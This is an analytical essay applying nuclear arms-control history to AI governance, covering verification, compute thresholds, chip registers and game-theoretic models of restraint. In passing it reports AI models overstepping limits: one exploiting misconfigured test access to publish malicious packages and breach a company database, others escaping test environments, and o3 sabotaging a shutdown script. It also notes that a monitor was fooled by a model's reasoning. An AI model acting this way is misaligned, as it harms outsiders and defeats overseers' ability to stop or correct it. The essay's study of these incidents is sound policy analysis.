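Scharre and Lamberth studied attempts to restrict weapons, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to modern treaties, and counted an attempt as successful if it restrained what governments did. They group the conditions for success into desirability and feasibility. A limit is desirable if the weapon seems cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising compared with its military value, and military value matters most. It is feasible if the line between what is allowed and what is banned is clear, armies can keep to it, each side can see whether the others comply, and few countries need to agree.

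Complete bans did better than partial ones. In the Second World War the major powers hardly used gas on the battlefield, but their attempts to spare cities from bombing soon collapsed. "No gas" is a simple rule, but complying with a rule that allows bombing near cities and not in them depends on where each bomb lands. The bans on arming Antarctica and the Moon were also clear, and the weapons they covered had little military value.

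These conditions are sensible, but Scharre and Lamberth used the same history to find them and to illustrate them. Scharre and Lamberth also provide no scale for military value or horror, so after a ban has failed, a reader can easily decide that the weapon must have been valuable.

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe tried to be more systematic by covering every technology that modern states have used as a weapon or as a platform for weapons. They found 24, which became 29 cases because some changed over time. They graded each case on whether an outsider can distinguish military from civilian use, and on how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to get closer to spot cheating, and if the technology is widely used, they will see many other secrets while they are there.

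| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Best prospects: long-range missiles after 1970, satellites before 1970 | Possible with limited inspection: warships, aircraft |
| Military use hard to recognise | Possible with close inspection: nuclear materials | Very poor prospects: cyber weapons, drones, satellites after 1970 |

Orbital weapons went from the category most favorable to arms control to the least favorable. In the 1960s there were few satellites, and American intelligence thought it could identify bombs among them. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The superpowers held talks on anti-satellite weapons three times between 1978 and 1989 but never reached an agreement. At one point the Soviets wanted the Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. A ban on weapons in orbit would probably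 have been harder to reach ten years later, which is good evidence for acting early.

Vaynman and Volpe offer another explanation for the failure of the 1964 missile freeze. At the time, the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, so the Americans wanted inspectors at both. By the early 1970s, the Soviets kept their missiles in silos and launched their spacecraft from open pads, so analysts could easily tell them apart. This separation, along with better satellite cameras, made SALT easier to verify.

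Vaynman and Volpe's scheme has weaknesses. They knew how each case had turned out when they graded it, and only two cases fall in the best box. The Biological Weapons Convention is in the worst box, where agreements should fail, but they count it in their favour because nobody could verify compliance. That makes the theory rather hard to refute. The scheme also has a gap in the case of lasers, where the difficult distinction is between two military uses, blinding soldiers and blinding their gunsights. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the worst box as well.

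### What a list of treaties leaves out

Governments often make arms control agreements without verification. At a workshop in Uppsala in April 2026, researchers sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how much oversight they had. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera et al., 2026) describes four levels, from strongest to weakest: an independent body checks compliance, governments report on themselves, governments only consult each other if one has a complaint, or there is no oversight. The last group is the largest, with about 50 agreements, or nearly 40 percent.

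Governments signed 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, the most of any decade. They signed none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. The categories may be slightly imprecise, because Wan and colleagues include SALT in the main era of independent inspection, although SALT had no inspectors.

Wan and colleagues call the lack of oversight a fragile political choice. That is sometimes true, but the naval powers of the 1920s could watch each other's shipyards without inspectors, and a ban on a weapon that nobody wants hardly needs checking. The 40 percent figure includes all of these cases.

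A list of signed treaties also doesn't show whether governments kept them. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Antarctic Treaty each count as one agreement, regardless of how well governments complied. The list also leaves out restraint without a treaty. In the late 1970s the United States planned to deploy neutron bombs in Europe. These would have killed people while doing less damage to buildings. The United States halted the deployment after public protests, and no country has openly built large numbers of them since.

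The list also leaves out proposals that failed, so it can't show how often attempts to ban wanted weapons succeed. Suppose diplomats propose 20 bans on weapons that governments have little interest in, and 15 become treaties. They also propose 80 bans on weapons that governments do want, and five become treaties. A quarter of the treaties would then cover wanted weapons, but only one in sixteen proposals to ban such weapons would have succeeded. The missile freeze proposed in 1964 and the MIRV bans proposed in 1970 never became treaties, and both would have covered weapons that the superpowers wanted.

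## Must AI restraint wait for large capabilities?

Governments have mostly kept early limits on weapons they did not much want. The United States and China both want AI, so it looks more like the missiles that the superpowers limited late, or the MIRVs that they left out of the 1972 agreements. That suggests an argument for waiting:

1. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their strategic weapons only after building large arsenals.
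2. The arsenals helped to cause the limits, because they gave officials experience, led to crises and let governments decide that they had enough.
3. Limits on AI need the same causes.
4. Limits on AI must therefore wait until countries have very capable systems.

Anyone who offers this as advice must also assume that countries can survive the wait.

The premises don't show that AI restraint must wait for large capabilities. If large arsenals only helped nuclear arms control, limits on AI would be harder to reach before large capabilities exist, but not impossible. The best defence of "must" is that in 26 years the superpowers never capped a long-range offensive weapon before building it in quantity, but this was only one rivalry. Zaidi and Dafoe similarly warn that a single large shock could have changed the outcome of the years from 1943 to 1951. They advise looking at how officials formed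 beliefs and responded to information, and giving less weight to how things turned out. Satellites also helped make the 1972 limits possible, and their usefulness didn't depend on large arsenals, since they could have monitored fifty silos as easily as a thousand.

### How large is large?

In 1946 an official with the right clearance could count the American bombs. AI capabilities can't be counted that way, but METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon on largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

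AI also seems to be speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this at the company that makes the Claude models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), a summary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the difference. The plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

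AI progress is uneven. METR tested models by having them design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research group Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

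People who want to wait for large capabilities before limiting AI need to specify which capabilities they mean. If a model that can do three days of an expert's programming is enough, they have no reason to keep waiting. If they mean systems that could defeat a rival country, the limits would come after the capability that most needed them.

### The incidents of 2026

The part of the argument about experience has changed most in the past year, because AI models have now broken into real companies. Anthropic describes four such incidents, all during security exercises in which Claude had to break into a practice machine and retrieve a secret. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but it did have access because somebody had misconfigured the exercises.

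In the worst case, the model Claude Mythos 5 set out to upload malicious code to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. To open an account it needed an email address, and to get the email address it needed a phone number, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one. When that failed, it found a free disposable email service. It then published three versions of a malicious package, which 15 systems installed, and used a password leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

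Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's researchers reran it from various points in the record with stronger hints that the systems were real. It mostly carried on, and stopped only when they gave it unambiguous evidence.

Other organisations had similar experiences. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that OpenAI had disclosed nine days earlier that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests, though in this case the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

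People have learned from this experience that a model can harm outsiders while pursuing an assigned task. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not reveal the problem. One type of automated monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the events as not real. The company has since added tests, monitors and rules for outside partners, much as the US government tightened its safeguards after nuclear accidents.

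It is less clear that the incidents have taught governments what to limit. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the exercise. The models were also running without the safeguards used in released versions. In July the company said the incidents were closer to operational failures, but by September it had decided that the models' reasoning was biased towards carrying on and that their conduct was reckless. The sickness of the *Fukuryu Maru*'s crew was obvious without an experiment, whereas the company that built the models needed weeks and several kinds of experiment to reach its view. A government that would rather not believe that view can easily dispute it.

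Zaidi and Dafoe anticipated this difficulty in 2021, describing AI's accident risks as more "subtle, theory dependent, or fantastic seeming" than those of nuclear weapons. The risks seem less fantastic now, but assessing them still requires interpretation.

Lessons about AI may also go out of date faster. Officials in 1960 could still rely on what they had learned about fallout in 1954, but an official who understands how one AI model fails can't assume the next one will fail in the same way. In a re-creation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is unsure how well the lower figure reflects their behaviour in the real world.

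So lack of experience is no longer a good reason to delay rules on testing and isolating models. It is a better reason to doubt a cap on capability, since nobody has shown where to set it. Waiting longer will help settle the level only if testing improves faster than the models do.

### Waiting for a warning

A crisis might persuade governments to restrain AI where incidents like these have not. But both sides would have to understand it in roughly the same way, and it would have to happen while they could still act on it.

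During the Cuban missile crisis, both leaders knew whose missiles were in Cuba and who could order them out. The cause of an AI disaster might be much harder to identify. A company whose network has failed may not know at first whether the cause was a foreign government, a criminal using a model, or a model doing something nobody had asked for. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, points out that nuclear arsenals have known locations and chains of command, while most AI risks do not. If a president called Beijing about a runaway model, the officials there might never have heard of it and be unable to shut it down.

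People may also understand a warning and conclude that they should build up rather than accept limits. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model had found thousands of unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, see this as a demonstration of offensive power and ask why adversaries would want meaningful rules on it. The Soviet government drew both conclusions from the Cuban missile crisis, that it should accept limits and that it should build up.

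Timing is the harder problem. Even the hotline between Washington and Moscow took eight months to agree on after the Cuban missile crisis. At METR's current rate, the time horizon of AI models would more than quadruple in eight months. Over two years of negotiation it would grow about a hundredfold, from 27 hours to about 2,700, which is more than a working year. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long. But negotiators who began after the warning would be trying to limit systems quite different from those that had frightened them.

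The events of 2026 were a small test of what warnings achieve, and the result was about what the Cuban missile crisis would lead one to expect. The incidents and new warnings from researchers moved the risk of self-improving AI to the centre of public debate, and the heads of rival companies called for restraint. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* explains why the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) quotes an October poll in which 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Washington and Beijing agreed in September to hold a formal dialogue on the subject.

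A larger shock might do more, especially if diplomats had already drafted a proposal. So even someone who believes only a crisis can produce limits on AI has a reason to start work on them now.

### No obvious plateau

The greatest difficulty for the argument is that AI may have no equivalent of a sufficient arsenal. Once a country has assured destruction, also called a secure second strike, more nuclear weapons add little. Zaidi and Dafoe contrast this with AI, where they see "no obvious plateau" in strategic value. If they are right, governments could wait indefinitely without reaching the condition that made the 1972 ceiling tolerable.

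METR's assessment seems to support them. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious. He now expects AI to take over AI research sooner than he had thought, but he is only moderately more inclined to expect an explosive acceleration after that. He argues that the doubling in speed at Anthropic rules out the view that a shortage of computing power was already slowing progress severely, but that the shortage could still do so later.

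This evidence is about what the models can do, but the plateau that mattered in the Cold War was in what weapons were worth. Engineers could have kept building bigger bombs, but the value levelled off because there were only so many cities to destroy. AI could likewise keep improving after the advantage it gives over a rival has stopped growing. A country with missile submarines can devastate an enemy that has much better AI, unless that AI can find the submarines or block the orders to fire. If it can't, nuclear deterrence limits what an AI lead is worth in war.

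The limit would not cover everything, because a lead in AI could still bring faster economic growth, better intelligence and better cyberattacks, none of which nuclear-armed submarines can deter very credibly. McNamara set a standard for how many warheads were enough, but it may not be possible to set one for these uses of AI. Dodge and Hochberg argue that the best counter to a sophisticated AI is a better one. In that case, how much AI each country needs depends on how much its rival has, and there is no natural place to stop. Nuclear planners who aimed at the other side's missiles had the same problem.

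### If every warhead were worth the same

A thought experiment shows how much depended on the plateau. Suppose every nuclear warhead were worth as much as the first, perhaps because each one won its owner a fixed amount of territory or trade, and inspectors could miss 5 percent of each side's warheads. The table compares the value of the hidden warheads in this case with their value if each warhead were worth half a percent less than the one before. The first warhead is worth 1 in both cases.

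| Declared warheads | Hidden warheads | Value if every warhead is worth the same | Value if each is worth 0.5 percent less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 500 | Almost 0 |

In the right-hand column, cheating increases as arsenals grow, but it matters less. Large arsenals gave the superpowers this slack. When every warhead is worth the same, there is no such slack, and the gains from cheating grow a hundredfold from the first row to the last.

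Unequal totals would also be harder to accept. If every missile had counted equally, Nixon would have had to insist on parity in 1972, or on something of equal value in return. The weaker side would have resisted unequal totals just as firmly. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) similarly predicts that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place.

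In this imaginary world, limits would come earlier than 1972 or not at all. The best time to agree on them would be while stocks were small, when inspectors could miss little and neither side could be far ahead. After that, each year of building would make agreement harder. Small stocks would not guarantee success, because a government that expected to win the race would have more to gain from racing. But waiting would have no advantage, so if AI resembles this case, the nuclear record is a reason to seek limits soon.

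### If the first bombs could launch themselves

Now imagine nuclear weapons that are ordinary except that each has a 2 percent chance every year of launching itself at a target nobody chose. A country with nine bombs would face a 17 percent chance of at least one such launch in any given year. With 170, the American stockpile in 1949, the chance would be 97 percent.

Governments would quarrel much less over who disarms first. In 1946 giving up the bomb meant losing an advantage, but here it would also remove a danger at home. Being cheated might then be only as bad as a successful deal is good, in which case a government that disarms first would need to be 50 percent sure that its rival would follow, compared with 80 percent in the 1946 example. A government might even scrap its own bombs without waiting for anyone else.

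Limits would probably come earlier, but only if the defect were obvious and hard to repair. If engineers promised to fix it within a year, officials would pay the engineers and keep building. They did this after real accidents, which led to safer bombs but not fewer. If American officials put the risk at 2 percent and Soviet officials thought the Americans had made it up, there would be no agreement. And if the first launch that nobody ordered started a general war, limits might never come.

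The documented AI failures are a mild version of this, since the models were carrying out an assigned task when they attacked targets nobody had chosen for them. The drop from 80 percent to 30 percent in Anthropic's re-creation will encourage people who think the fault is repairable. If the rate falls to nearly zero and stays there in more capable models, this case for early limits becomes much weaker. If it rises again, delaying limits until the arsenal is larger means more chances of an accident.

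### Surviving the wait

The superpowers avoided nuclear war from 1946 to 1972, but that is weak evidence of how dangerous those years were. If the risk of war was 1 percent a year, they had a 77 percent chance of avoiding it for all 26 years, and if the risk was 3 percent, they still had a 45 percent chance. The outcome therefore makes the lower figure only somewhat more believable.

The case for optimism about AI is that companies are finding failures while the damage is still small and can correct them in the next model. Nuclear deterrence still discourages war between the great powers. A short wait for restraint would also mean less exposure to risk than a 26-year wait.

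But competition may make waiting more dangerous. Harris School of Public Policy's *New Research Finds Competition Can Make the Race for Artificial General Intelligence* reports that a race can reduce safety, presumably because a company or government that stops to test may lose its place. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, warn that if rivals believe American AI will let the United States dominate them, they may take extreme action to prevent it, even if the belief is wrong. A country that expects permanent defeat has less reason to be patient than the Soviet Union had when it could expect its own bomb within a few years.

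Waiting also increases the number of countries and companies that have to agree. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara 2024) notes that many AI technologies are easy to copy once invented. Nuclear weapons didn't spread this way, because each new owner needed its own supply of fissile material. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers use many companies' models, Chinese models went from a small minority of the traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September, according to Yang. Governments can't easily use a treaty to recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded it.

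### The case against any limit

Dodge and Hochberg oppose early limits on AI more completely than people who only want to wait. They think China favours arms control because it intends to cheat. They argue that American courts would make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. China is also behind in chips and the best models, so it would gain from slowing everyone down even if it kept its word.

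They find plenty of cheating in the past. Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles in full view of governments that lacked the will to enforce it, and the Soviet Union had a poor record of compliance. They add that cheats keep learning about a forbidden weapon while honest parties stop. The Soviet Union, for example, ran a secret germ weapons programme after the Americans had given up theirs.

They also think that arms control is the wrong tool for AI. Inspectors can count missiles, but one model can draft a legal brief in the morning, write fraudulent emails at noon and help design a protein that evening, with nothing for an inspector to see. What matters is computing time, trained models, engineers and electricity, and they doubt that anybody can inspect or cap these. (Claude largely wrote this part of their paper, as they disclose.)

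Finally, they believe that a country needs its own advanced AI to be a great power, so a lead given up to a dishonest rival might be very hard to recover. They want the United States to deny China chips, cloud computing, software and talent, and to develop its own AI as fast as possible. They cite estimates that the United States and its allies will keep their hold on these inputs for five to ten years.

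The point about cheating is sound, since a limit that only the United States obeyed would be worse than none. But it is an argument for checking compliance, and their claim that nobody can do so is in tension with their own plan. To deny China advanced chips, the United States has to know where the chips are, including those already sold. Their evidence of smuggling and of Chinese customers renting restricted chips through the cloud shows how difficult that is for export controls as well as treaties. Watching chips inside China would be harder than controlling sales to it, but the two tasks share much of the same work.

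If they are right about the lead, the timing also favours an early bargain, because a country whose main advantage will fade in five to ten years can get more for it now than later. Salib would use the threat of restricting trade to get China to agree to a mutual deal. An essay in Lawfare argues that a truce can make sense even in a close race. When two countries are nearly level, cooperation can help both to get transformative AI at about the same time, which preserves the balance between them.

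Dodge and Hochberg don't really address the problem of AI systems that act outside human control. They report an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when instructed to allow the shutdown. They conclude that controlling the spread of such systems is "incredibly important". Yet their proposal protects the United States only from other countries' AI, and would have American companies build AI as quickly as they can.

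The argument that limits on AI are impossible, because rivals are dishonest and the technology has no countable parts, does not support waiting. If those obstacles rule out limits now, they will also rule them out when the systems are larger.

### When restraint pays

*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, November 2026) takes the opposite position, that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Others who have used game theory disagree. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which cooperation gives the two countries the most economic growth but each does better by sabotaging the other. An essay in Fortune (2026) compares the situation to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can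 catch a stag together or each catch a rabbit alone. Both prefer the stag, so neither has a reason to defect unless he expects the other to.

Much of this disagreement is over how likely a race is to end in disaster for everyone. Suppose a government values winning the race at 10, losing it at −20, a disaster at −90 and mutual restraint at 0. If both countries race and avoid disaster, each has an even chance of winning. The table shows the government's average result for two estimates of the risk, assuming for simplicity that the risk is the same whether one country races or both do.

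| | 5 percent risk of disaster | 20 percent risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It races and the rival holds back | 5 | −10 |
| Both race | −9 | −22 |
| It holds back and the rival races | −24 | −34 |

In this illustrative example, a government that puts the danger at 5 percent does better by racing whatever its rival does, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. At 20 percent, it does better by holding back if its rival does too, so the game is a stag hunt. The game changes at 10 percent. Martin and Kelly's conclusion therefore holds for governments that take the danger seriously enough.

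Even then, a government that puts the risk at 20 percent should race unless it is at least 55 percent confident that its rival will hold back. Wagman (2026) states this condition without numbers in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, writing that each side needs enough confidence that the other is also constrained. That confidence can come from inspection or from a rival's visible behaviour, and doesn't require the two governments to like each other.

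Under this calculation, both governments must believe that the danger is high before they will restrain themselves, and that could happen before large capabilities exist. If Washington puts the risk at 5 percent and Beijing puts it at 20, Washington will race, and Beijing will race because Washington does. More capable systems might convince both governments of the danger by failing more dramatically, but they would also increase the value of winning, which raises the level of risk at which each government would choose restraint.

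## Preventive limits on AI: proposals, checks and agreements

Even if two governments feared a disaster enough to hold back, they would still have to agree on what to limit. They can't count AI capability directly, so they would have to choose something they can define, such as the computing power used to train a model, a particular dangerous skill, the use of AI to develop new AI, or military uses of AI.

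In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue for restraint before a technology takes military forms or becomes difficult to restrict. Their "anticipatory arms control" is close to a preventive limit, but it also covers AI companies' choices, such as whether to release a model. They expect little help from existing treaties. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Negotiators at that year's review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty deleted every mention of AI from their draft.

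### Training runs above a threshold

In August 2026 Daley described an agreement under which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run that would use more than a set amount of computation. Neither country would have to stop training larger models, but each would get some warning of what the other was building. Daley thinks this would be easier to agree on than a cap on capability.

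AI companies, cloud providers and the operators of large computing centres would have to keep tamper-evident records. A joint technical body would compare the records with chip inventories and ask for a visit if they didn't match. In the simplest version only the United States and China would join, but they would also need help from other countries that host advanced chips, because otherwise a company could train its model abroad.

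Any threshold goes out of date because engineers keep learning to get the same capability from less computation, so a legal training run may eventually produce the kind of model the threshold was meant to catch. Some models also gain abilities by computing for longer when they answer a question, which needs no new training. Daley therefore defends the threshold only as a near-term measure.

### Dangerous capabilities

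In April 2026 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research centre, brought together more than 100 experts from governments, universities and AI companies. They met in Pacific Grove, California, where biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering at the Asilomar conference in 1975. The organisers later published seven principles, one of which is that AI must not enable attacks on nuclear and biological facilities.

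If governments made this principle binding, companies could not release a model that could give serious help with such an attack. The companies with the most capable models would have to join, along with any that let the public download models nearly as good. Testers would measure how well a model performed tasks that an attacker would need to carry out. Shaw and colleagues want shared standards and thresholds for these tests but do not propose a particular test or passing score.

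Testers can examine a model only after somebody has trained it, so a limit of this kind restricts release and use. That might keep a dangerous model away from terrorists, but the government of the country that built it could still use it. Shaw and colleagues also think the danger depends far less on the model than on who uses it, what information it can reach and which decisions it can influence. A model could pass every test and still become dangerous when somebody connects it to an automated laboratory.

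Companies and governments have already restricted access to AI models without a treaty or the consent of rivals, but these steps did not restrain rivals. Anthropic held back its Mythos Preview model in April 2026 because the model was good at finding software flaws. According to Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026), the US Commerce Department ordered the company in June to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models.

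### AI research by AI

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published a report on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. The company wrote that slowing down would probably be good if it were possible, but that it would require several well-funded companies at or near the frontier, in more than one country, to agree to stop under the same conditions. Each would also have to be able to verify that the others had stopped, so that none could use the slowdown to get ahead in secret.

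These conditions for an agreement don't specify what a company would have to stop doing. Goldstein reports that AI models now write 80 percent of the code at Anthropic, so a ban on using AI for AI research would be hard to define there. A limit on the computing that companies use for research would be easier to define. Anthropic expects the supply of computing to entirely determine the pace of progress once AI does the research. If so, inspectors could monitor the research by monitoring the chips, but they would have to count thousands of small experiments, most of them far below any threshold for a single training run.

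Goldstein objects that Anthropic never mentions China when it discusses how to manage this transition. Chinese companies would have to take part, and so would chip designers and manufacturers, especially TSMC in Taiwan. Anthropic acknowledged that governments took decades to build the inspection arrangements and trust behind the 1987 missile treaty, and wrote that "we don't have that long".

### Military uses

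Another of the seven principles is that decisions to use nuclear weapons must remain under meaningful human control. It would forbid a system that could order a launch on its own, and it would be complete only if all nine nuclear-armed countries accepted it. Outsiders would find it almost impossible to check, because the evidence is in software and procedures inside command posts that no government will open. But leaders have strong reasons of their own to keep control of their nuclear weapons, so this limit may need less checking than most.

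A human who formally makes the decision may still depend heavily on AI. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe an American plan to connect nuclear command and control to a wider system that uses AI to sort information and speed up commanders' decisions. An officer with a few minutes to act might approve whatever the system recommends. Fujimoto and Benz also cite an experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, and most occasionally took violent or nuclear action. Those models are several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

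Inspectors can measure a missile against an agreed physical standard, but Fujimoto and Benz know of no measurement that would show in advance whether an AI system will do harm. They think it may be too early for formal limits and point instead to confidence-building measures, in which governments tell each other about their military AI without promising to restrict it.

### How many chips could be missing

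A threshold on training compute would require a register of advanced chips, and the register would have gaps, just as plutonium accounts do. The size of the gap can be estimated the same way as for fissile material, by multiplying the total by the fractional error. The numbers that follow are illustrative.

Suppose a country has 5 million advanced chips and the register could be wrong by 2 percent, so that 100,000 chips could be missing. Each can perform 10^15 operations a second, and a training run makes use of 40 percent of that. In 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the missing chips could perform

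100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations.

If the threshold is 10^26 operations, the figure in California's law on frontier AI, the missing chips could carry out three training runs of that size or one run three times as large. Outside estimates for GPT-4, released by OpenAI in 2023, are about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the larger run would use roughly fifteen times as many.

Goldstein writes that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by more than 300 percent a year since 2022, which taken literally means that it more than quadruples each year. Suppose, more cautiously, that a country's capacity triples in a year because it adds 5 million new chips, each twice as fast as the old ones, and that inspectors do their job as well as before.

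| | At the start | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips in the country | 5 million | 10 million |
| Chips that could be missing | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Their capacity, measured in original chips | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Operations they could perform in 90 days | 3 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^26 |
| Possible runs of 10^26 operations | 3 | 9 |

If engineers also halved the computation needed for a given capability during the year, the missing chips could do about six times as much as they could at the start.

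The missing chips are still only 2 percent of the total, and how much they matter depends on what the other government fears. If it fears falling behind, and both countries may openly train models of any size, a secret 2 percent is unlikely to decide the race. If the agreement caps the size of legal training runs, a secret run could be larger than any legal one. If a model becomes dangerous at some fixed level of computing, perhaps because it can then design a pathogen, the absolute amount of hidden computing matters, and the same 2 percent error becomes more serious each year as the total grows.

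Growth can also help inspectors, because new chips soon outnumber old ones. If manufacturers registered every new chip at the factory and inspectors lost track of only 0.2 percent of them, the missing chips would have the capacity of 120,000 original ones after a year, an increase of a fifth instead of a tripling. A good register that starts now would therefore cover most computing capacity within a year or two, even if nobody ever found the chips already missing. Nuclear inspectors never had this advantage, because plutonium from the 1950s is as useful in a bomb as plutonium made later.

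### Where chips differ from uranium

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years, but chips fail and are overtaken by faster ones, so cloud companies usually write off their servers after five or six years. If chip speeds doubled every year, a chip hidden for five years would be 1/32 as fast as a new one. To keep a useful secret stock, a country would have to keep diverting chips, and each diversion would give inspectors another chance to notice.

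Chips also need electricity, unlike stored plutonium. With cooling and other equipment, 100,000 of them might draw 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. Training a large model also requires fast networks, because the chips constantly exchange results. Chips scattered among a thousand office buildings would be far less useful for training, though they could still run finished models.

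Anthropic nevertheless calls training runs "far easier to conceal than missile silos", while Daley describes a large one as "a reasonably visible industrial event". Both descriptions are fair. A satellite can photograph a data centre, its cooling equipment and its power lines. But a data centre, unlike a missile silo, has more than one use, and the photographs can't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

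A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anybody who has them and enough chips can run the model. Weights are much harder to account for than chips or uranium. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a wallet. An audit can in principle detect a theft of plutonium because less is left in the store, but copying a file of weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft.

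A single server with eight advanced chips can hold and run a model of that size, so a register that could be wrong by 100,000 chips will not reveal who is using a stolen copy. Chip accounting can help prevent an illegal training run but can't undo one. Daley likewise points out that an inspector who discovers a run after somebody has copied the model is too late to give warning. An agreement would therefore need checks that work during training.

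### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Better instruments, including AI systems that analyse the data, should make all of these checks more reliable. Daley argues that they could also make an agreement harder to reach. Like Coe and Vaynman, he starts from the problem that the access needed to prove compliance also exposes secrets. He thinks that AI makes the problem feed on itself:

1. A country reports only how much computing its companies use. A rival combines the reports with electricity use, satellite photographs, job advertisements and published research. It works out when a laboratory runs its experiments and how reliable the country's computing centres are. It can also store the reports and analyse them again with a better model in five years.
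2. Because of this risk, the country agrees to report less.
3. The rival is now less sure that the country is complying.
4. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's own government use that doubt to demand stricter checks, much as opponents of a nuclear test ban used the theory that a huge cavern could muffle an explosion.
5. Stricter checks need more access, which makes the original fear of spying worse.

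Suppose that checking an agreement takes 40 reports a month and that a government will tolerate up to 60. A deal is possible. Better analysis then reduces the number needed to 30, but because each report now reveals more, the government will tolerate only 25, and a deal is no longer possible. If the government had still tolerated 45, there would have been less room for a deal but enough. The outcome depends on how far each number falls, and Daley has no measurements of either. He has shown how better monitoring could prevent an agreement, but not that it will.

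One way to protect secrets might be to design each check to establish a single fact, as the scanner at the Soviet missile factory did. Daley wants inspected countries to be able to confirm what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He cites research that measured and reduced the leakage of secrets in six narrow verification tasks, but warns that nobody has shown this would work across a whole agreement against a government's spies. Delayed reporting would also protect secrets, but it would weaken the warning the agreement is supposed to give.

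Another reply is that a rival may learn most of these secrets anyway, as the Americans did with Soviet silos once they had satellites. If AI lets intelligence agencies infer a laboratory's schedule from its power use and hiring, rivals will learn less from official reports. Better spying could then make an agreement easier to reach.

Daley also suggests a way to deal with domestic opponents. Before negotiating positions harden, scientists from both countries would test the monitoring, using assumptions about cheating that both countries had already accepted, and others would repeat the tests. This would make it harder for opponents to raise a new technical objection each time a deal came close, though it would not settle how much risk is acceptable. An international group of scientists spent two decades on similar work before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, but AI negotiators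 would need results much sooner.

None of these measures would persuade a government that expects to win a permanent lead. Daley accepts that such a government would lose by giving its rival any warning, and that his proposed agreement is plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to last.

### What governments and companies have done so far

The United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). They had just held the first session when Roytburg (2026) published *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* on 24 September, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington.

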